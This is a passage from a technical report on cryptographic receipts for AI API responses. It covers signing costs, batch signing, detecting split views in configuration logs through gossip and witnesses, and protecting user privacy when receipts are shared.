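For the client's checks, Guan provides the only direct measurements, from a prototype of AEX. The test ran on one Ubuntu computer with a gateway, two proxies and a simulated provider, and the gateway did the checking that a client would do. After three warm-up runs, Guan timed 20 runs in each of five scenarios:

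| Scenario | Median checking time (ms) | Median time to complete response (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 0.495 | 2.287 |
| Stream with a signed checkpoint | 0.843 | 243.371 |
| Request changed by two proxies | 0.952 | 2.609 |
| Response changed on the way back | 0.710 | 2.225 |
| Stream changed on the way back | 1.491 | 243.028 |

All 100 responses passed verification. The two streams were slow because the simulator paused twice for 120 milliseconds. Their first chunks arrived in under two milliseconds.

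These figures are good evidence that the cryptography takes little time, but weak evidence about how long a real user would wait. The tests involved no real model, no network distance and no runs without signatures for comparison. The medians also don't show unusually slow runs. Each run fetched the signers' keys afresh, up to three times, but from servers on the same machine. Across the internet, a single fetch might take tens of milliseconds, far longer than the check itself. AEX doesn't use a log, but verifying an inclusion proof of 14 to 20 hashes should add only microseconds.

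A client that has saved the provider's keys and the tree head can probably check a receipt in about a millisecond. The first check could take a few hundred milliseconds if the client has to look up the provider's key, download the tree head and fetch the proof one after another. Downloading them when the program starts would keep this delay out of the first response.

### A billion responses a day

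A provider that sends a billion responses a day with one receipt each would make about 11,600 signatures a second on average and produce 265 gigabytes of receipts a day. With the working figures above, signing would use about 40% of one processor core for Ed25519, or one and a half cores for ML-DSA-44. Streaming every response would double this, and the busiest hour might double it again. Even so, a handful of cores could do all the signing for a service that needs a huge number of AI chips to run its models.

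The request rate isn't unusual for web infrastructure. *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2026) reports that Cloudflare handles 102 million HTTP requests a second, nearly 9,000 times this rate, though Cloudflare doesn't sign each response in this way.

Storage costs more if the provider keeps copies. A year of Ed25519 receipts comes to 97 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, the provider would pay about $1,900 a month by the end of the first year. With ML-DSA-44, the archive would reach 957 terabytes and cost about $19,000 a month. The provider could cut the Ed25519 archive by over 40% by storing the version and log fields once for each configuration and tree head, since only 152 of each receipt's 265 bytes are specific to a response. It could also leave storage to the customers, who have the stronger reason to keep receipts, but then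 it would have no copies to check a customer's claim against.

These calculations cover only the receipts. They leave out any cryptographic proof that the model ran, and the engineering work of keeping keys, manifests and servers in sync, which would probably cost far more than the computing.

### Signing many responses at once

A provider can reduce the number of signatures by signing responses in batches. Joseph and colleagues describe a method that uses a small Merkle tree. The server collects 32 messages, hashes each one with a fresh random value, combines the hashes into a tree and signs the root. Each recipient gets that signature and the five hashes needed to connect its own message to the root. The server performs one slow signing operation instead of 32, but must also compute a few dozen quick hashes.

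Each recipient's signature grows by 116 bytes, whichever scheme signs the root. An elliptic-curve signature nearly triples, from 64 to 180 bytes, while an ML-DSA-44 (formerly Dilithium2) signature grows by 5%, from 2,420 to 2,536 bytes.

Receipts would need a slightly larger version of the scheme by Joseph and colleagues, which uses 16-byte hashes, half the usual length, because an outside forger can't predict the random values. But a provider chooses those values itself. With about 2^64 attempts, which a large company might be able to make, it could find two different receipts with the same 16-byte hash and later swap one for the other. Using 32-byte hashes would make this infeasible and raise the added size to 196 bytes. An Ed25519 receipt would then take 461 bytes instead of 265, to save about 32 microseconds of computing.

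The wait to fill a batch is the bigger drawback. If 1,000 servers share the billion responses equally, each finishes about 12 a second and needs 2.8 seconds to fill a batch of 32. A server could sign whatever had arrived after 10 milliseconds, but most of its batches would contain a single response. A central signing service could fill a batch in 2.8 milliseconds, but it would have to rely on each server's report of its own configuration, a weakness that separate keys for each deployment avoid. Signatures take so little computation that a provider would need a special reason to accept this weakness, such as a rule that all its keys must stay in tamper-resistant hardware that signs slowly.

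Signing in batches is much more useful when one customer receives all the responses. Suppose the insurer submits 10,000 claims overnight and collects the summaries in the morning. With a separate ML-DSA-44 signature on each, the receipts would total 26 megabytes. If the provider signs one root for the whole job, each receipt needs only its other fields and a 16-byte random value, because the insurer has every receipt and can rebuild the tree. The total drops to about 2.2 megabytes, less than 10,000 separate Ed25519 receipts would take. If one claim later goes to court, the insurer can compute the 448-byte path for that receipt and hand it over with the signed root, without disclosing the other 9,999 receipts.

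## Comparing receipts between users to detect a split view

A client that checks only its own receipts can't detect a split view, in which the log operator shows different people different histories. According to *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on looking up log entries privately, every lookup scheme needs help from an outside party to detect a split view.

### One log with two histories

Suppose the provider wants to save computing time by handling the insurance company's requests with a system prompt that calls for very short answers. The provider wants to hide this from the researchers who watch the log, and the log operator agrees to help.

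| | Shown to the insurer | Shown to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 0 to 48,212 | Identical | Identical |
| Entry 48,213 | Configuration with the special prompt | Configuration with the usual prompt |
| Entries 48,214 to 48,229 | Identical | Identical |
| Tree size | 48,230 | 48,230 |
| Root hash | a94f27...6103be | 31d8b5...e07c42 |

The insurer's software finds nothing wrong. The provider's signature is valid, and the nonce and hashes match. The log operator has signed the root hash cited in the receipt, and the inclusion proof leads from the special configuration to that root. The tree head the software saved last week covers only entries that both histories share, so the consistency proof succeeds too. The developer can see from the manifest that the system prompt has changed, but not what it now contains. A researcher who runs the log checks on the public history also finds nothing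 wrong.

The operator can't later switch the insurer back to the public history undetected, because no consistency proof exists from the insurer's version to the public one. So the operator has to add every new entry to both versions for as long as the insurer uses the log.

A provider willing to sign false receipts can cite the usual configuration while running the special prompt, which is easier than creating a split view. It needs a split view only if something keeps its receipts accurate, such as protected hardware that hashes whatever the server loads.

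The insurer and a researcher can expose the split by comparing their tree heads. Both heads have the operator's signature and cover 48,230 entries, but their roots differ. A list of entries has only one root, so the operator must have signed two different lists. Anyone with the operator's public key can confirm this without seeing the entries or trusting either party. Nobody can frame an honest operator this way without stealing its private key.

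Two tree heads of different sizes prove less on their own than two of the same size. Their holders can ask the log for a consistency proof, but if the heads come from a split view, no such proof exists, and the operator will return an error or stop answering. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft standard for comparing views of certificate logs, notes that outsiders may be unable to distinguish this from a network fault.

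A researcher can avoid this problem with a configuration log because the log is small enough to copy in full. At about a kilobyte per manifest, 48,230 entries take up 48 megabytes. The largest certificate log listed in *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey of auditing methods, held over 1.4 billion entries. Suppose the researcher's signed tree head covers 48,300 entries and the insurer's covers 48,230. From the copy, the researcher can compute the root of the first 48,230 entries and the hashes, at most 17, that connect it to the signed root of all 48,300. If the insurer's signed root differs from the computed one, the evidence is as conclusive as two signed heads of equal size with different roots.

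The tree heads show that the log operator misbehaved, but not what it was hiding or whether the provider knew. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used software that searches a protocol model for possible attacks and found the same gap for web certificates. When browsers shared only tree heads, an auditor could blame the right log but couldn't tell whether a certificate authority had also misbehaved, because the auditor never saw the certificate. The auditor could blame both when browsers shared certificates and their signed certificate timestamps (SCTs).

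An AI client can fill part of this gap by adding the manifest, its inclusion proof and the provider's signed authorization for the server's key. The authorization names the configuration entry and contains nothing about the user's request. Together, these show that the provider deployed a configuration that is missing from the public history. Unless it runs its own log, the provider could still claim that the log operator deceived it too, by showing it the false history when it checked its own submission.

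### Getting tree heads to other people

Browsers start with little to compare, because an SCT has no root hash. An AI client gets a tree size and root hash with every response, and it obtains the operator's signed tree head as part of its normal checks. To share that tree head, the client sends 136 bytes in binary form, containing the log identifier, tree size, root hash and signature. It only has to send a tree head when a receipt cites a new one. If the provider's servers cite the same tree head all day, each client sends one short message a day, and most clients can compare heads with the same tree size.

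Users shouldn't compare receipts through the provider. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) explains why, using the example of two users, Alice and Bob, who can communicate only through the server they are auditing. The server can replace the data they send each other. Signatures would prevent this if Alice had Bob's real public key, but when Bob gets a new phone, the server can give Alice a fake key.

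Kucherenko and colleagues' solution relies on the contacts users of a messaging app already have. A user with a new phone meets one contact in person, for example to scan a QR code. The other contacts accept the new key only after a majority of that user's contacts have confirmed it. As long as the server hasn't compromised too many people close together in the network, either everyone ends up with the same data or at least one honest user gets proof that the server misbehaved. The protocol isn't ready for deployment because it assumes that every user is online in every round. Companies that call an API have no contact lists, so an outside place to compare receipts seems more practical for them.

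Nordberg and colleagues described several such meeting points for browsers. In SCT Feedback, a browser saves the certificates and SCTs it receives from a website and sends them back on later visits. If an attacker impersonates the site, the browser sends the false certificate to the real site after the attack ends, and the site can forward it to auditors. This reveals nothing new to the site, which already knows about the visits.

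Copying SCT Feedback directly would mean sending receipts back to the AI provider, which may be responsible for the split view, whereas the website in SCT Feedback is a victim of the attack. A better recipient is the company whose product uses the model. If the insurer offers policyholders an app that answers questions with the provider's model, the app can send its receipts to the insurer, which already knows who uses the app. The insurer would have to run software to collect the receipts, and Nordberg and colleagues expected that some websites would never install the equivalent software for SCT Feedback.

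In STH (signed tree head) Pollination, browsers leave tree heads at any participating website and pick up others that earlier visitors left there. This can work even if few websites take part. The draft allows only tree heads less than 14 days old, from logs that issue at most one an hour, so each log has at most 336 in circulation. The limit is mainly for privacy, but it also prevents flushing, in which an attacker floods a pool with messages until the pool deletes the incriminating one. At a kilobyte each, all the current tree heads from 20 logs fit in 6.56 megabytes, so a pool never has to delete one early.

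Competing AI providers could run such pools. Software that calls models from two companies could send each company the other's tree heads in a request header, and either company would have a good reason to publicize a rival's split view. Nordberg and colleagues recommend sending tree heads over a connection already in use, because an attacker can't block them without also disrupting ordinary traffic.

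In a Trusted Auditor Relationship, the client sends its SCTs and tree heads directly to an auditor it has chosen. Nordberg and colleagues expected this to be the rarest method because it gives a person's browsing history to a third party, but it would probably be the most common among companies that call AI models. The insurer's own proxy already sees every receipt, and an auditor that gets only the tree heads learns little more than which log the insurer's provider uses.

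### A simulated year of gossip

*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) gives some idea of the overhead. In its design, browsers and websites exchange tree heads in the headers of ordinary web traffic. In the simpler version, each side keeps the largest tree head it has seen and asks the log for a consistency proof whenever it receives a tree head of a different size. In the other version, each message contains two tree heads and the proof that connects them, so the recipient rarely has to contact the log.

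Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of traffic in 112 countries, with a new tree head every two hours. The simulation included 287 popular websites and about 2.5 million browsers, equal to 0.1% of internet users in those countries.

| | Tree heads only | Tree heads with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra log connections per 100 secure web connections | 8.58 | 0.0058 |
| Browsers with a tree head from the last 24 hours | 74% | 70% |
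| The same, if google.com is the only participating website | 67% | 64% |

Without gossip, fewer than 22% of browsers had such a recent tree head if they remembered which SCTs they had already checked. Passing on the proofs removed nearly all the extra load on the log, and using one very popular website worked almost as well as using 287. AI clients could therefore start with a single busy pool, perhaps at the registry from which developers download client libraries. However, the simulation measured only how well tree heads spread and included no attacks, so it is weak evidence about how often gossip would detect one.

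### What browsers did instead

Browsers didn't adopt peer gossip. The draft by Nordberg and colleagues expired in July 2018. Treitz notes that browsers have no standard way to contact each other and that home routers and firewalls often obstruct such connections. The blog agwa.name (2018) describes an intermediate plan in which Google would check the tree heads and distribute them with Chrome's updates, and Chrome would fetch inclusion proofs through DNS.

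Chrome eventually chose to send a sample of SCTs to Google, as Stark and Thompson (2020) proposed in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*. Google checks whether the certificates appear in the logs as promised. This can also expose a split view, because a certificate that a log showed only to the victim would be missing from Google's records. The audits began with users who had opted in to sharing security data. In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) announced plans to include everyone who hadn't turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites.

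By 2023, Chrome's audits depended on the user's Safe Browsing setting, as DeBlasio described in the discussion thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing. With the default setting, it first makes a lookup that partly hides which SCT it is checking, and uploads the certificate and the site's name only if Google should know the SCT but doesn't. With enhanced protection, it uploads them immediately.

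*Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024) reports figures from Chrome's engineers. Chrome selects one in 10,000 candidates and skips SCTs on a list of 1,024 popular ones. A user with the default setting can send at most three full reports in total, and the engineers expect most users to make few audits or none. The audits have still caught real faults, including the Sabre 2025h1 log missing its deadline for adding certificates. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the system is good at finding accidental faults but "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack".

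Chrome previously required every certificate to be in at least one Google log. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, reports that Chrome dropped this rule in April 2022, after introducing the audits. Treitz compared five browsers and found that only Chrome was known to audit SCTs. Firefox and Safari do not, and Treitz found no information for Edge and Brave.

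Stark and Thompson acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by using the false certificate on only a few people, watching a target's traffic first to learn whether the target sends reports, or blocking the reports. In *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, Thompson (2020) proposed making reports survive temporary failures. If Chrome keeps trying to send a report, the attacker has to control the victim's connection for much longer to block it.

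Meiklejohn and colleagues divide auditing into querying, in which the client finds out whether the log contains an entry, and reporting, in which an auditor learns that an entry is missing. They found that many proposals handle querying but don't settle how a client could report privately. AI clients can query easily, because the provider can send them the proofs and the whole log would fit on a phone, but they still have to solve reporting.

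### The chance that a victim reports

Suppose the log operator shows a false history to m users, and each of them shares tree heads with probability p. If these users take part independently, and someone with the true history also shares tree heads, the chance of exposing the split is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^m
```

Treitz gives the same formula for Chrome's audits, where p is the chance that a client audits a certificate and m is the number of false certificates sent to such clients.

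| Users who take part | 1 target | 10 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a fraction p of users compare receipts, the chance of detecting a split view reaches 95% when about 3/p users are targeted. If one user in 10,000 takes part, that means about 30,000 targets.

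The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose 1% of users take part because 1% of companies share all their tree heads and the rest share none. If the 300 targets all work for one company, the chance of detection is 1% instead of 95%. An attacker who can tell which users take part can avoid them, which reduces the chance of detection to zero however many targets there are.

However, victims get repeated chances to detect the split because the operator has to keep showing them the false history. A client that shares the log data for one response in 10,000, chosen at random each time, would have a 9.5% chance of exposing the split after 1,000 responses and a 95% chance after 30,000. The insurer might reach 30,000 responses in a month. Chrome's audits benefit less from repetition because the browser keeps a record of the certificates it didn't select for reporting. Tree heads are so small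 that most AI clients could share all of them instead of sampling. The value of p would then depend mostly on whether popular client libraries, many of which the providers publish, share tree heads by default.

Gossip doesn't protect a single target who doesn't take part in it, so a customer who fears being singled out should make its own comparison. The insurer could download the public tree head from an independent copy of the log each day, preferably over a different network, and compare it with the one in its receipts. This would work even if no other customer took part, and the insurer wouldn't have to send anyone its receipts.

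A user with several devices can also compare the records on each one. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for tamper-evident conversation records in which the user and the provider both sign a Merkle root covering all the conversations in an account. The user's phone and laptop first synchronize, then pause all chats and send each other their signed roots over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, the server has given the devices different records. The hash of each exchange covers a model configuration field, which could contain the hash of a log entry.

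Two differing account roots are weaker evidence of deception than two conflicting tree heads, because an honest account's root changes with every message. The procedure that Xing and colleagues give for outside verifiers accepts any two validly signed roots that differ, so it would treat roots from Monday and Tuesday as proof of deception. A log avoids this problem because each tree head includes the number of entries, and a signed counter would do the same for accounts. Comparing records across devices also fails if the provider shows the same false record to all of them.

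### Stopping a split view with witnesses

Witnesses can protect a single target before the client accepts a response. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for each log. When the log operator presents a new tree head, the witness checks a consistency proof and countersigns only if the log has grown without changing earlier entries. After an honest witness signs the public tree head with 48,230 entries, it will refuse to sign the insurer's version. If the client requires enough countersignatures, it will reject the false history.

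The number of signatures a client requires determines how many witnesses the operator must corrupt to maintain a split view. Suppose a client trusts M witnesses and requires N signatures. Two conflicting tree heads need 2N signatures, so at least 2N − M witnesses must sign both. If the client requires three of five, one corrupt witness is enough if the operator shows one history to two of the honest witnesses and the other history to the remaining two. If it requires five of seven, the operator needs three corrupt witnesses. With two of five, the operator needs none, because it can show each history to a different pair of honest witnesses. Clients should therefore require signatures from well over half of the witnesses they trust.

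Sigsum, a logging system for signed data, already uses this method. Its designers assume that an attacker controls the signer's key, the log and a few of the witnesses. The proof of logging comes with the data, so the user's software makes no extra connections. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes the file that lists which logs and witnesses the software should trust and sets how many countersignatures it requires. An AI provider could likewise send the countersignatures with each new tree head.

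Witnesses for general use are still at an early stage. According to transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, Google's team was running test witnesses in 2026 but was still preparing one for production.

Comparing tree heads between users remains useful even with witnesses. Whoever publishes the client software usually chooses the trusted witnesses, so a provider could fill the list in its own library with friendly companies. If those companies signed two conflicting histories, users could still detect the split by comparing tree heads.

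Users can also supply entries that the log operator withholds. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that witnesses don't examine a log's contents. The operator could get one history countersigned for everybody, then refuse to give researchers entry 48,213. The researchers would know an entry was missing but not what it contained. A customer served under that entry would have the manifest and could publish it, and anyone could check its hash against the countersigned root.

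Treitz suggests holding monitors accountable too, by having each one give clients a signed receipt that identifies the state of the log it examined. The monitor then couldn't later deny having seen a suspicious entry. Treitz presents this as a demonstration, not a finished design.

### Spotting a rare configuration

A provider can also single out a customer without splitting the log. It can log the special prompt among hundreds of other new entries and serve it only to the insurer. Everyone then sees the same log, and every proof succeeds. Researchers can see the entry, but they can't tell how many customers it affects.

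Pooled receipts would provide that information. Suppose 3,000 clients report which configuration served them under a certain model name this week:

| Configuration entry | Clients |
|---|---|
| 48,213 | 2,861 |
| 48,198 (the previous version) | 138 |
| 48,221 | 1 |

The insurer is the only client that reported entry 48,221. If the configuration in that entry served one client in 1,000, the chance that none of the other 2,999 clients in the pool reported it would be 0.999^2,999, or about 5%. So the insurer can be fairly confident that the configuration served fewer than one client in 1,000, if the clients in the pool are typical of all clients.

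A rare configuration may have an innocent explanation. The provider could be testing a new filter on a few customers, following a local law or using a standby model during an outage. The developer can compare the manifests to see which component differs, then ask the provider why.

Clients can concentrate their reports on unusual cases. Lehmkuhl suggested that Chrome audit the least popular 5% of its traffic at a rate of one in 2,500 instead of one in 10,000, which would raise the total number of audits by about 15%. An AI pool could publish a list of common configurations. Clients would report those only occasionally but report every configuration that isn't on the list. If a few dozen configurations serve most of the traffic, the pool would receive few reports. However, a report of a rare configuration could identify the customer who sent it.

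A dishonest provider could distort the counts by setting up 1,000 fake clients, serving them all the special prompt and having them report genuine receipts. This would make the insurer's configuration look common. Signatures can't prevent this because the provider signs the receipts. The pool would have to count each known organization once, which would exclude anonymous users. Fake clients couldn't hide a split view, though, because two conflicting signed tree heads would still prove it, however many reports those clients submitted.

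## Keeping receipts from exposing users

The more receipts people compare, the harder it is for a provider or log operator to cheat unnoticed. But each shared receipt is also a small record of what someone did, and at the insurance company some of those records concern policyholders' illnesses. A receipt can expose users in five ways:

| Source of the leak | What someone could learn | Who could learn it |
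|---|---|---|
| Request and response hashes | The text, if it is short or predictable | Anyone who gets the receipt |
| A rare tree head or configuration entry | That two requests came from the same user | The provider, the log operator and any company helping them |
| A lookup of an entry or key | Which provider or model someone uses, and when | The log operator or a DNS resolver |
| The list of components that ran | The subject of the request, if a specialized model answered it | Anyone who gets the receipt |
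| The provider's signature | That a leaked response is genuine | Anyone who gets the text and the receipt |

### Guessing a request from its hash

Suppose a policyholder uses the insurer's app to ask whether the policy covers treatment for an illness. The app inserts the diagnosis into a fixed template, and the receipt contains a plain SHA-256 hash of the resulting request. Someone who has the receipt and knows the template can find the diagnosis by hashing the request with each of the roughly 70,000 codes in a standard list and looking for a match. A single graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so trying every code takes 70 microseconds. If the template also includes a date of birth, there are about 2.6 billion combinations, and the search takes 2.6 seconds.

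The response can be even easier to guess. If the software asks for a one-word decision, "approve" or "refer", the attacker needs at most two tries. Leaving out the response hash doesn't help if the signature covers the text directly, as in the closing seal Flores proposes for streamed responses, because anyone with the provider's public key can test each word against the signature.

A salt prevents this, as it does for a secret system prompt in the manifest:

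```
request_hash  = SHA-256(salt_1 ‖ request)
response_hash = SHA-256(salt_2 ‖ response)
```

Each salt is 32 bytes long and secret, so an attacker who guesses the right diagnosis can't confirm it. With two salts, the insurer can prove what the answer was without letting the recipient test guesses about the request. The client and the server can derive both salts from one random secret that the client sends with its request. The secret isn't included in the receipt, so the receipt stays the same size.

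The client's nonce can't replace the salt. Guan recommends including a nonce in the request hash, partly to prevent guessing, but it does so only while it is secret. In Guan's sample attestation, the nonce appears in the same object as the request hash, so an attacker who obtains a shared copy can add the nonce to every guess, and the search again takes 70 microseconds. The nonce still helps privacy somewhat, because two users who ask the same question get different hashes. Guan's hash of a non-streamed response includes no nonce, although a random ID elsewhere in the response may protect it by accident. Flores uses a plain hash of the request body.

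Salting requires the client to store a 32-byte secret with each response. If the client loses the secret, it can't match the receipt to the text without the provider's copy. When the provider deletes a conversation, it should also delete its copy of the secret, or it could still test guesses about the text against the receipts it kept.

### Tracking users through the log

A provider normally knows which account sent a request, so a hidden tag becomes useful when one person has two accounts, goes through a reseller, or uses an insurer's app that sends every request under the insurer's account. If clients report the size of their saved tree so that the provider knows which proof to send, an unusual size lets the provider link a client's requests, like a tracking cookie.

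Entry 48,213 is in every tree with at least 48,214 entries, so in a log of 48,230 entries the provider can choose from 17 tree sizes for its receipt. If the log operator signs a tree head for each size, the provider can sort users into 17 groups by the size their receipts cite, and every proof will still succeed.

The gossip draft by Nordberg and colleagues limits tree heads to one an hour and a maximum age of 14 days, mainly because of this kind of tracking. If a million users were spread evenly over the 336 tree heads this allows, nearly 3,000 would share each one. With one tree head a day, there would be only 14, each shared by over 71,000 users.

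Following several logs weakens this protection. If a client shares one tree head from each of two logs, there are 112,896 possible combinations, or about nine users for each. With three logs there are 38 million, enough to give each of the million users a different one. Nordberg and colleagues also describe how one website could give a visitor several older, less common tree heads so that a cooperating site could recognize the visitor later. Competing AI providers that passed on each other's tree heads could do the same. Sending only the newest tree head from each log would make this much harder.

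Certificate logs haven't kept to such limits. When Meiklejohn and colleagues queried logs once a second in November 2021, two of Google's returned 60 different tree heads in a minute. Browsers that followed the draft would have ignored both logs. A configuration log changes slowly enough to issue one tree head an hour, but a new configuration might then wait up to an hour for a tree head that covers it. In an emergency, the provider could switch to a configuration it had logged in advance or issue a signed promise to log the new one.

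Clients also need to know that others received the same tree head. *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022) describes a method for messaging apps in which each client fetches the current tree head through an anonymous network without identifying itself. The server would have to pick one person's request out of millions to give that person a different tree head. An AI client could fetch the tree head the same way and compare it with the one in its receipt. The protection would be weaker while a log is new, because each client would have far fewer others to hide among.

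Configuration entries can also serve as tags that identify users. A provider can log the same secret system prompt again with a new salt, which changes the entry's hash, and serve that entry to only one person. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a real change to the prompt. Tagging a million users would add a million entries, which researchers would notice, but a few dozen could pass as routine updates. The client can reduce the risk by publishing an entry only if it is on a list of common configurations. However, a rare entry may be the best evidence that the provider has singled someone out, so the client should send it privately to an auditor.

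### Looking up an entry without revealing it

The manifest names the provider and the model. If a client asks the log about an entry, the log operator can see the client's network address and infer which model it uses. The main ways to avoid or limit this have very different costs:

| Method | What others learn | Data for a log of 48,230 entries |
|---|---|---|
| The provider sends the proof with the response | Nothing new | At most 512 bytes per new configuration |
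| The client downloads the whole log | The log operator learns that the client follows the log | 48 MB, then about 1 MB a day |
| The client downloads only the entry hashes | The same | 1.5 MB, then about 32 KB a day |
| The client asks for all hashes with a certain 8-bit prefix | The log operator learns a group of about 188 possible entries | About 6 KB per query |
| The client asks through a relay | The relay learns who is asking, and the log operator learns which entry | Under 1 KB per query |

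The daily figures again assume 1,000 new entries a day.

For most clients, the proof sent with the response is the best choice. But Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a dishonest log could build each inclusion proof on a different tree head. If the client then asked the log for a consistency proof from that tree head to the one it had saved, the log operator could work out which entry the client was checking. The provider should therefore send the consistency proof too.

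A company can download the whole log and compute all its own proofs. Web browsers can't do this with certificate logs because the hashes alone for the active logs would have taken up 185.6 gigabytes at the time of Meiklejohn and colleagues' survey.

Hash-prefix queries are much less private than the group of 188 suggests. Chrome uses them to audit certificates. According to the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, each query contains a short prefix of the hash, the prefix length and a brief description of the browser, but no cookies. Lehmkuhl told Chrome's engineers that their privacy analysis had overlooked how unevenly people visit websites. Most certificates that match a prefix belong to sites that hardly anyone visits, so Google, which answers the queries, could usually narrow each one down to two plausible candidates. DeBlasio agreed that this was an oversight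 but considered the leak small, because Chrome checks so few connections and even two candidates leave some room for denial.

The same problem would be worse in a configuration log because most of its entries are old. If 40 configurations are in use and a client asks about one of them, there is an 86% chance that none of the other 39 has the same 8-bit prefix. The log operator could then identify the configuration by ignoring the retired ones.

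Relays hide the client's address. *SCT Auditing*, a set of Cloudflare slides by Heimberger, notes that this protection depends on the relay and the log operator not sharing what they know, and that an observer may still be able to match queries to users by their timing. Nordberg and colleagues add that a client that requests all its proofs at once reveals which entries belong together, even if the log operator doesn't know who the client is.

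Private information retrieval uses cryptography to let a client fetch a record without revealing to the server which one. The server has to process the whole database for each query, because otherwise it could rule out the records it skipped. *Distributional Private Information Retrieval* (Lehmkuhl, Henzinger and Corrigan-Gibbs, 2025) reduces this work by copying popular records into a smaller database. The client chooses between the two databases at random, regardless of which record it wants. For certificate audits, this cut the server's work by a factor of 12, but some lookups fail and the client has to try again later. A configuration log is so small that downloading the whole log makes more sense.

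Even if its queries are private, a client that contacts the log after every new response shows when its user is working. *ZipPIR* (2026) has clients check a fixed number of certificates at regular intervals so that the server can prepare its answers in advance. AI clients could adopt the same schedule to hide this timing.

Key lookups also leak information, because a client that looks up a provider's DNS record reveals to its DNS resolver which AI company it is about to contact. Flores recommends using encrypted DNS, caching each record for as long as it remains valid, and downloading the whole register of providers instead of single entries.

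### When a leaked conversation is harder to deny

If someone publishes an embarrassing chat today, the person who wrote it can say the screenshot is fake. With a receipt, anyone can check that the provider signed the response. Flores intends this, writing that "durable evidence can be shown to anyone".

A receipt could help a user in court, but it could also be used as evidence against them. Xing and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted chat records as evidence that a company's product had caused harm. A receipt would help such plaintiffs if the company disputed what the chats said. But in *United States v. Rinderknecht*, investigators used the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent.

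Courts already accept chat records without receipts, relying on seized devices, company logs or admissions. Receipts would therefore probably harm users more outside court, for instance by making a blackmailer's threat more credible. A user could still deny typing the request, because the signature shows only what the provider received and sent. In the system that Xing and colleagues propose, the user also signs the record, which makes it stronger evidence. But a user who only wants to hold a provider to its commitments has little reason to sign.

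A thief who steals a conversation and its receipt can't show that they match without the secret from which the client derived the salts. The insurer can keep these secrets in a separate, well-guarded store for as long as a claim might lead to a dispute. A consumer chat app could delete them after a month unless the user chooses to keep them. Neither approach protects users from the provider, which can keep its own copy of the secret or sign the conversation again.

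Disclosing only part of a conversation is also hard. Many chat programs send the entire conversation with each new message, so proving one request means revealing everything before it. The provider could hash each message with its own salt and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. The user could then reveal one message and prove that it was part of the request. The client and server would have to agree on how to divide a request into messages, which is more error-prone than hashing the raw bytes. Users could also leave out context that changes a message's meaning, so a court would be right to ask for the rest.

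### A receipt that is safe to share

The provider can make sharing easier by dividing the receipt into two parts before signing it:

```
configuration part = version, log, entry_hash, entry_index,
                     tree_size, root_hash
exchange part      = time, nonce, request_hash, response_hash
signed data        = configuration part ‖ SHA-256(exchange part)
```

The client still receives all the fields, so the full receipt stays at 265 bytes in binary form. Before sharing the receipt, the client replaces the exchange part with a hash of that part. The reduced receipt is 209 bytes and contains neither content hash, but an auditor can still verify the provider's signature and see which configuration entry the receipt cites. Nobody can guess the exchange part from its hash, because that part contains a random nonce and two salted hashes. If the insurer later needs to prove what a summary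 contained, it can hand over the exchange part, the text and the salt.

If several models worked on the answer, the list of components also belongs in the exchange part, because an entry for a model that handles only medical questions would reveal the subject of the user's question. But an auditor then can't count how often each component appears. Schmalbach would leave some details out of receipts altogether, including the model's private reasoning and the thresholds for safety filters. A receipt can record that a fallback happened because the first provider had reached its rate limit, but leave out the limit itself.

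Publishing even the reduced receipt could expose the user, because the provider could look up the signature and find the account. To detect a split view, clients need to publish only the tree head signed by the log operator, which an honest log gives to everyone. If a tree head is too old for the pool or the log can't connect it to a newer one, the client should send it to an auditor, since it may be evidence of an attack.

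The auditor could misuse or ignore the reports it receives. Treitz found that an untrusted monitor can defeat the audit of a false certificate by receiving the certificate and doing nothing. Sending reports to a second auditor reduces that risk but exposes the user to one more organization. Nordberg and colleagues forbid auditors to pass on a browser's certificate timestamps until they have been mixed with timestamps from many other clients. An auditor of AI receipts could likewise publish only totals, and privately warn the insurer if nobody else has reported its configuration.

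Two stronger methods seem less practical here. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes a zero-knowledge proof that lets a browser show that a log left out a certificate without revealing which one. The proof is about 330 kilobytes and takes five seconds to generate. Meiklejohn and colleagues object that the auditor can't investigate the fault or tell whether two reports concern the same certificate. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes encrypting each receipt so that only its owner can read it, and placing it in a public log. This would give the receipt an independent record, but the log would grow with every response, and anyone could copy the encrypted receipts and read them years later if the owner's key leaked.

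For most users, the following division seems sensible:

| Item | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response text | Private | It may contain personal or confidential information |
| Secret used to derive the salts | Private, stored apart from the text | Someone with both could prove that a leaked text is genuine |
| Time, nonce and salted content hashes | Private until a dispute | They link the receipt to one exchange |
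| List of components | Private until a dispute | It may reveal the subject of the request |
| Hash of the exchange part and the provider's signature | Auditor | The provider could trace a published copy to an account |
| Entry hash and index | Auditor, or public if the configuration is common | A rare entry may identify the user |
| Log identifier, tree size, root hash and log operator's signature | Public, if the tree head is recent and the log issues at most one an hour | Many users should have the same values |

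## What a receipt proves and how to strengthen it

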